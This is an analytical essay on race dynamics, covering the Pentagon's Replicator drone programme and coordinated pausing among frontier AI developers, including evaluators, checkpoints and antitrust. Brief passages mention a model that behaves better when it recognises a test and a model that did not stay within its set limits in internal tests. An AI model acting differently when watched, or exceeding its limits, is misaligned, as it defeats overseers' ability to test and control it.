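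The percentages come from assumptions, not data, and several of those assumptions are questionable. In the model, safety work always slows a team down, but a drone that attacks its own side wins few orders, so some safety work also helps a developer compete. The model also has a single race with a single winner, whereas real developers release many AI models and can learn from one another's accidents. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to the case where nobody knows anyone's capability. Public benchmarks have since shown developers roughly where they stand, which would put them in the more dangerous rows.

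In the model, the danger from information comes from knowledge of capability. This doesn't extend to knowledge of whether a rival is taking precautions, which would have made waiting easier in the two-ministry example. So a developer may speed up the race by publishing how close it is to a breakthrough, and may slow it down by proving that it is still testing.

### Replicator and the argument from China

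In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defense, promised to field thousands of affordable drones within two years and to learn how to buy them faster. She called the programme Replicator. Robertson (2025), in *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*, explains that Hicks worried about China's capacity to build ships, submarines, drones and missiles all at once. One Chinese company, DJI, controlled 90% of the consumer drone market.

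Senior officials told Robertson in January 2025 that Replicator was on schedule. In June Pete Hegseth told Congress that it had made "enormous strides", according to Responsible Statecraft. But a former official cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) said the forces had received only hundreds of drones by the August deadline. Several current and former officials told DefenseScoop (2025) much the same. The exact number is secret, as The Washington Times (2025) notes, so outsiders can't check either account.

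The radio station WJBC, citing a Wall Street Journal report, lists software failures, unreliable hardware and manufacturing delays among the causes. The Pentagon later moved the programme to a new group under Special Operations Command.

Replicator's defenders have a reasonable case. Officials told MeriTalk that the Pentagon had put thousands more drones on contract. Getting hundreds in two years is also quick for an organisation used to waiting ten years. Supporters quoted by The Washington Times (2025) say the more important aim was to change how the Pentagon buys. Aditi Kumar, a former official of the unit that ran the programme, said the idea was to "scale what's scalable" and look for other promising technology.

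But the target counted drones delivered by a date, so an unreliable drone counted as much as a reliable one. Factory delays were part of the trouble, so it's unclear whether more testing at the start would have produced more working drones. Replicator does show that promising to match a rival's numbers doesn't create the means to do so. The effort has since grown, and the Pentagon put more than $6 billion into uncrewed systems in the year to November 2026, according to MeriTalk.

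The argument about competition with China is strongest where it would be impossible to catch up after a late start. Steckler's warning about factories and training is the best example, but most of that preparation can go ahead during a trial.

A state gains nothing by rushing to buy drones that fail, and neither does its rival. The example's loss of 280 was calculated as if the neighbour's drones were certain to work. If they have the same 0.6 chance as the ministry's, and the two designs fail for unrelated reasons, the average loss is 168. Waiting is then worth 65 even if the neighbour is certain to commit, so the ministry should wait whatever the neighbour does. But if both states buy the same design, the neighbour's drones will work whenever the ministry's do, and the full 280 applies.

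A rival's demonstrated success therefore matters more than its orders. If the neighbour's drones hit their targets in a real war, the ministry has more to fear from falling behind. It also has better evidence that such drones work, and might raise its estimate of that probability from 0.6 to 0.8, which was enough in the earlier calculation to make immediate commitment the best choice. A parade or a press release should not much change either the danger of falling behind or the estimate that the drones work.

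Even technology that works may not win a war. Steckler reports that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of American air strikes in Iran without bringing strategic success. Anyone defending a strategy built on the claim that "speed wins" has to explain that result.

### What AI developers have done

Training the next model and releasing it to millions of people are both large-scale commitments for the developer of a leading AI model. The developer's own tests serve as the trial. Other people would bear much of the harm from a bad release, so a developer that counts only its own losses will commit too early even if it has no rival.

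Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, changed its policy on pausing development in February 2026. It had promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, but Semafor reported that under the new policy it would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had a point, because a company that stops alone may hand the lead to someone less careful. But if every developer in a close race followed that rule, none of them would pause.

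In June Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). A ministry that will wait if its neighbour does is in the same position. Felstead recalls that in 2023 an open letter calling for all developers to pause for six months attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no developer paused because none could be confident that the others would follow. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), describing the same pressure and asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down together.

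OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, twice limited or delayed a release without waiting for an agreement. It began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model in September, and Axios reported that it would limit the full hacking capabilities to a small group of testers. Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it in internal tests. In late November, the blogger thezvi noted in *AI #196* that OpenAI had since released Astra 6.2. The failed test therefore stopped a release despite the race with competitors, but apparently delayed the company by a couple of months at most. Outsiders would still want to know whether the new version had passed the tests that the old one failed.

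On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): outside evaluators with the same access as employees, common standards and limits among companies in democracies, and coordination with other governments, including China's. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to catch up. Within nine hours, the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) identified the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and President Trump's opposition.

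The companies then behaved quite differently.

| Company | What it did from October to November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Google | Released four Gemini 4 frontier models, the last on 18 November |
| OpenAI | Dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, then released Astra 6.2 |
| Anthropic | Released a small, cheap model in October, then put frontier releases on hold and delayed training its next model from November to January |

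IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* concluded in October that the companies' steady release of new products did not look like a pause. That is a little unfair, since a cheap model doesn't advance the frontier and Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting development. Google's releases are more relevant, but they don't necessarily break a promise either. The companies had endorsed a slower pace without defining it, so nobody could tell which of them were keeping to it.

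Anthropic has made the clearest sacrifice so far. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. No safety incident had forced the decision, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Smaller research projects continue and will recover some of the lost time (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, so it also risked disappointing new investors.

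Felstead reports that the length of software tasks that AI can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, the tasks a rival's AI could complete would get about 27% longer in six weeks if the rival kept going. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He said Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Anthropic has not published its standard for satisfactory progress, so if it ends the delay, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it met that standard or lost patience.

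OpenAI published its own proposals the same day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* acknowledges that the company's pause in September hurt its competitive position and calls for shared standards, so that companies don't lose out by being careful.

### Making mutual waiting credible

A company will wait more readily if it can see that its rivals are waiting too. Anthropic, as quoted by Felstead, says an agreement must state "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Any good gate needs these terms, but here several competitors would have to accept the same ones.

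NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes the checkpoints Amodei suggests. Once a model reached a defined level of capability, its developer would need evidence of particular safety properties before developing it further or releasing it. Felstead describes a more detailed scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and notifies other developers, who pause work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the safety thresholds are met. This removes much of the penalty for honestly reporting a failure, because rivals can't use the pause to get ahead.

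A shared pass mark is useful only if a pass is hard to fake. The blogger thezvi doubts, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that anyone could write rules for risk reports that a determined company couldn't game. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test could also pass without anyone cheating. Evaluators therefore need to see how a company trains and uses its models from day to day, as well as the final scores.

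Both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators that access, and Amodei compares these evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with some. But thezvi reports that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their trade secrets. Those secrets deserve some protection, because evaluators who leaked how close each company was to its next advance could make the race more dangerous in the way that Armstrong and colleagues describe. Evaluators could avoid this by publishing only whether a company had kept its commitments. *AI #196* mentions a recent OpenAI proposal that developers track the pace by publishing how well their new models predict text. This would make sudden acceleration visible, but it would create the same danger by showing each company how far behind it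 was.

Evaluators also have to catch violations quickly. In the two-ministry example, discovering the neighbour's order within a month removed most of the reward for not waiting. If evaluators visited only once a year, a violator could build up a lead for months. An evaluator based inside a company might notice within days that it had started a large training run, but not if the run was at a secret site.

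Verification between states is harder. Amodei welcomes the hotline the United States has set up with China for reporting AI incidents, but it can't reveal a secret project. The Toda Peace Institute argues that an agreement among democracies isn't enough and that the United Nations should develop verification methods based on experience with arms control. Those methods could take years to negotiate, so companies in one country will probably have to act first.

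A law would bind even companies that have signed no voluntary agreement. Amodei now wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent tests, embedded evaluators, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help to build the next one. He also wants regulators to be able to block training or release when a model's safeguards are inadequate for its capabilities. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait, which exempts safety research. In its proposal for federal rules, OpenAI also argues that democratic processes, rather than any one company, should set the pace of AI.

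American companies also need a law because agreeing with each other to wait may be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh such an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds, including agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause this way. The Supreme Court once rejected engineers' claim that competing on price would endanger public safety. The features that make a pause credible, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed.

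| Arrangement | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead | Would rivals wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone | Low | Not reliably |
| Each company signs separately with the same auditor, who can trigger a pause | Intermediate | More likely, if the auditor's rules bind them all |
| Companies sign a pausing agreement with one another | High | More likely, if someone verifies it |
| Congress orders companies to stop at set thresholds | Largely removed | Yes, within American jurisdiction |

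Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, looks for ways to let frontier labs cooperate on safety without abandoning competition law. Under one option, set out in Lawfare, antitrust authorities could announce, without any new law, that they will weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research instead of condemning cooperation outright. That would reassure company lawyers, although Felstead notes that private plaintiffs and state prosecutors could still sue.

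### The case against coordination

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei's plan depends entirely on the regulator. Freedom Bunker reports his complaint that Amodei wrote pages about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects established companies to write the rules and shut out newcomers, because only they can afford large legal teams. Other critics called the September understanding a cartel.

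These suspicions are reasonable. The companies that propose to slow down are already ahead, and a joint delay protects their position. Customers would wait longer for better products and could not tell how much of the delay had served safety. OpenAI itself writes that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. A delay would also hurt patients if AI would have sped up the search for a treatment, which is one reason Amodei rejects a complete pause.

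Coordination can also lead everyone to make the same mistake. Suppose three companies each use a different evaluator, and each evaluator has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it less than 1% of the time, compared with 20% if the companies share one evaluator and one test. A common minimum standard should therefore leave companies free to hire different evaluators and add their own tests.

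According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Two 90-day waits would use up six months of that lead if Chinese companies didn't wait and American ones did nothing useful in the meantime. The real loss would be smaller, because American companies could keep selling the model and doing safety research. Amodei also wants to preserve the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips, and thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does. But nobody can measure the lead well, and a mistake would be hard to undo.

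All these objections are stronger against an agreement on pace than against one on tests. Companies could agree, or the law could require, that nobody releases a model above a certain capability until outside testers confirm that it met a pass mark published beforehand. Each company would still choose its own release dates, and one that did its safety work faster could release sooner. Small companies would face no new duties until their models reached the threshold, which answers part of Le Pogam's complaint. Established companies would still lobby hard over where to set the threshold.
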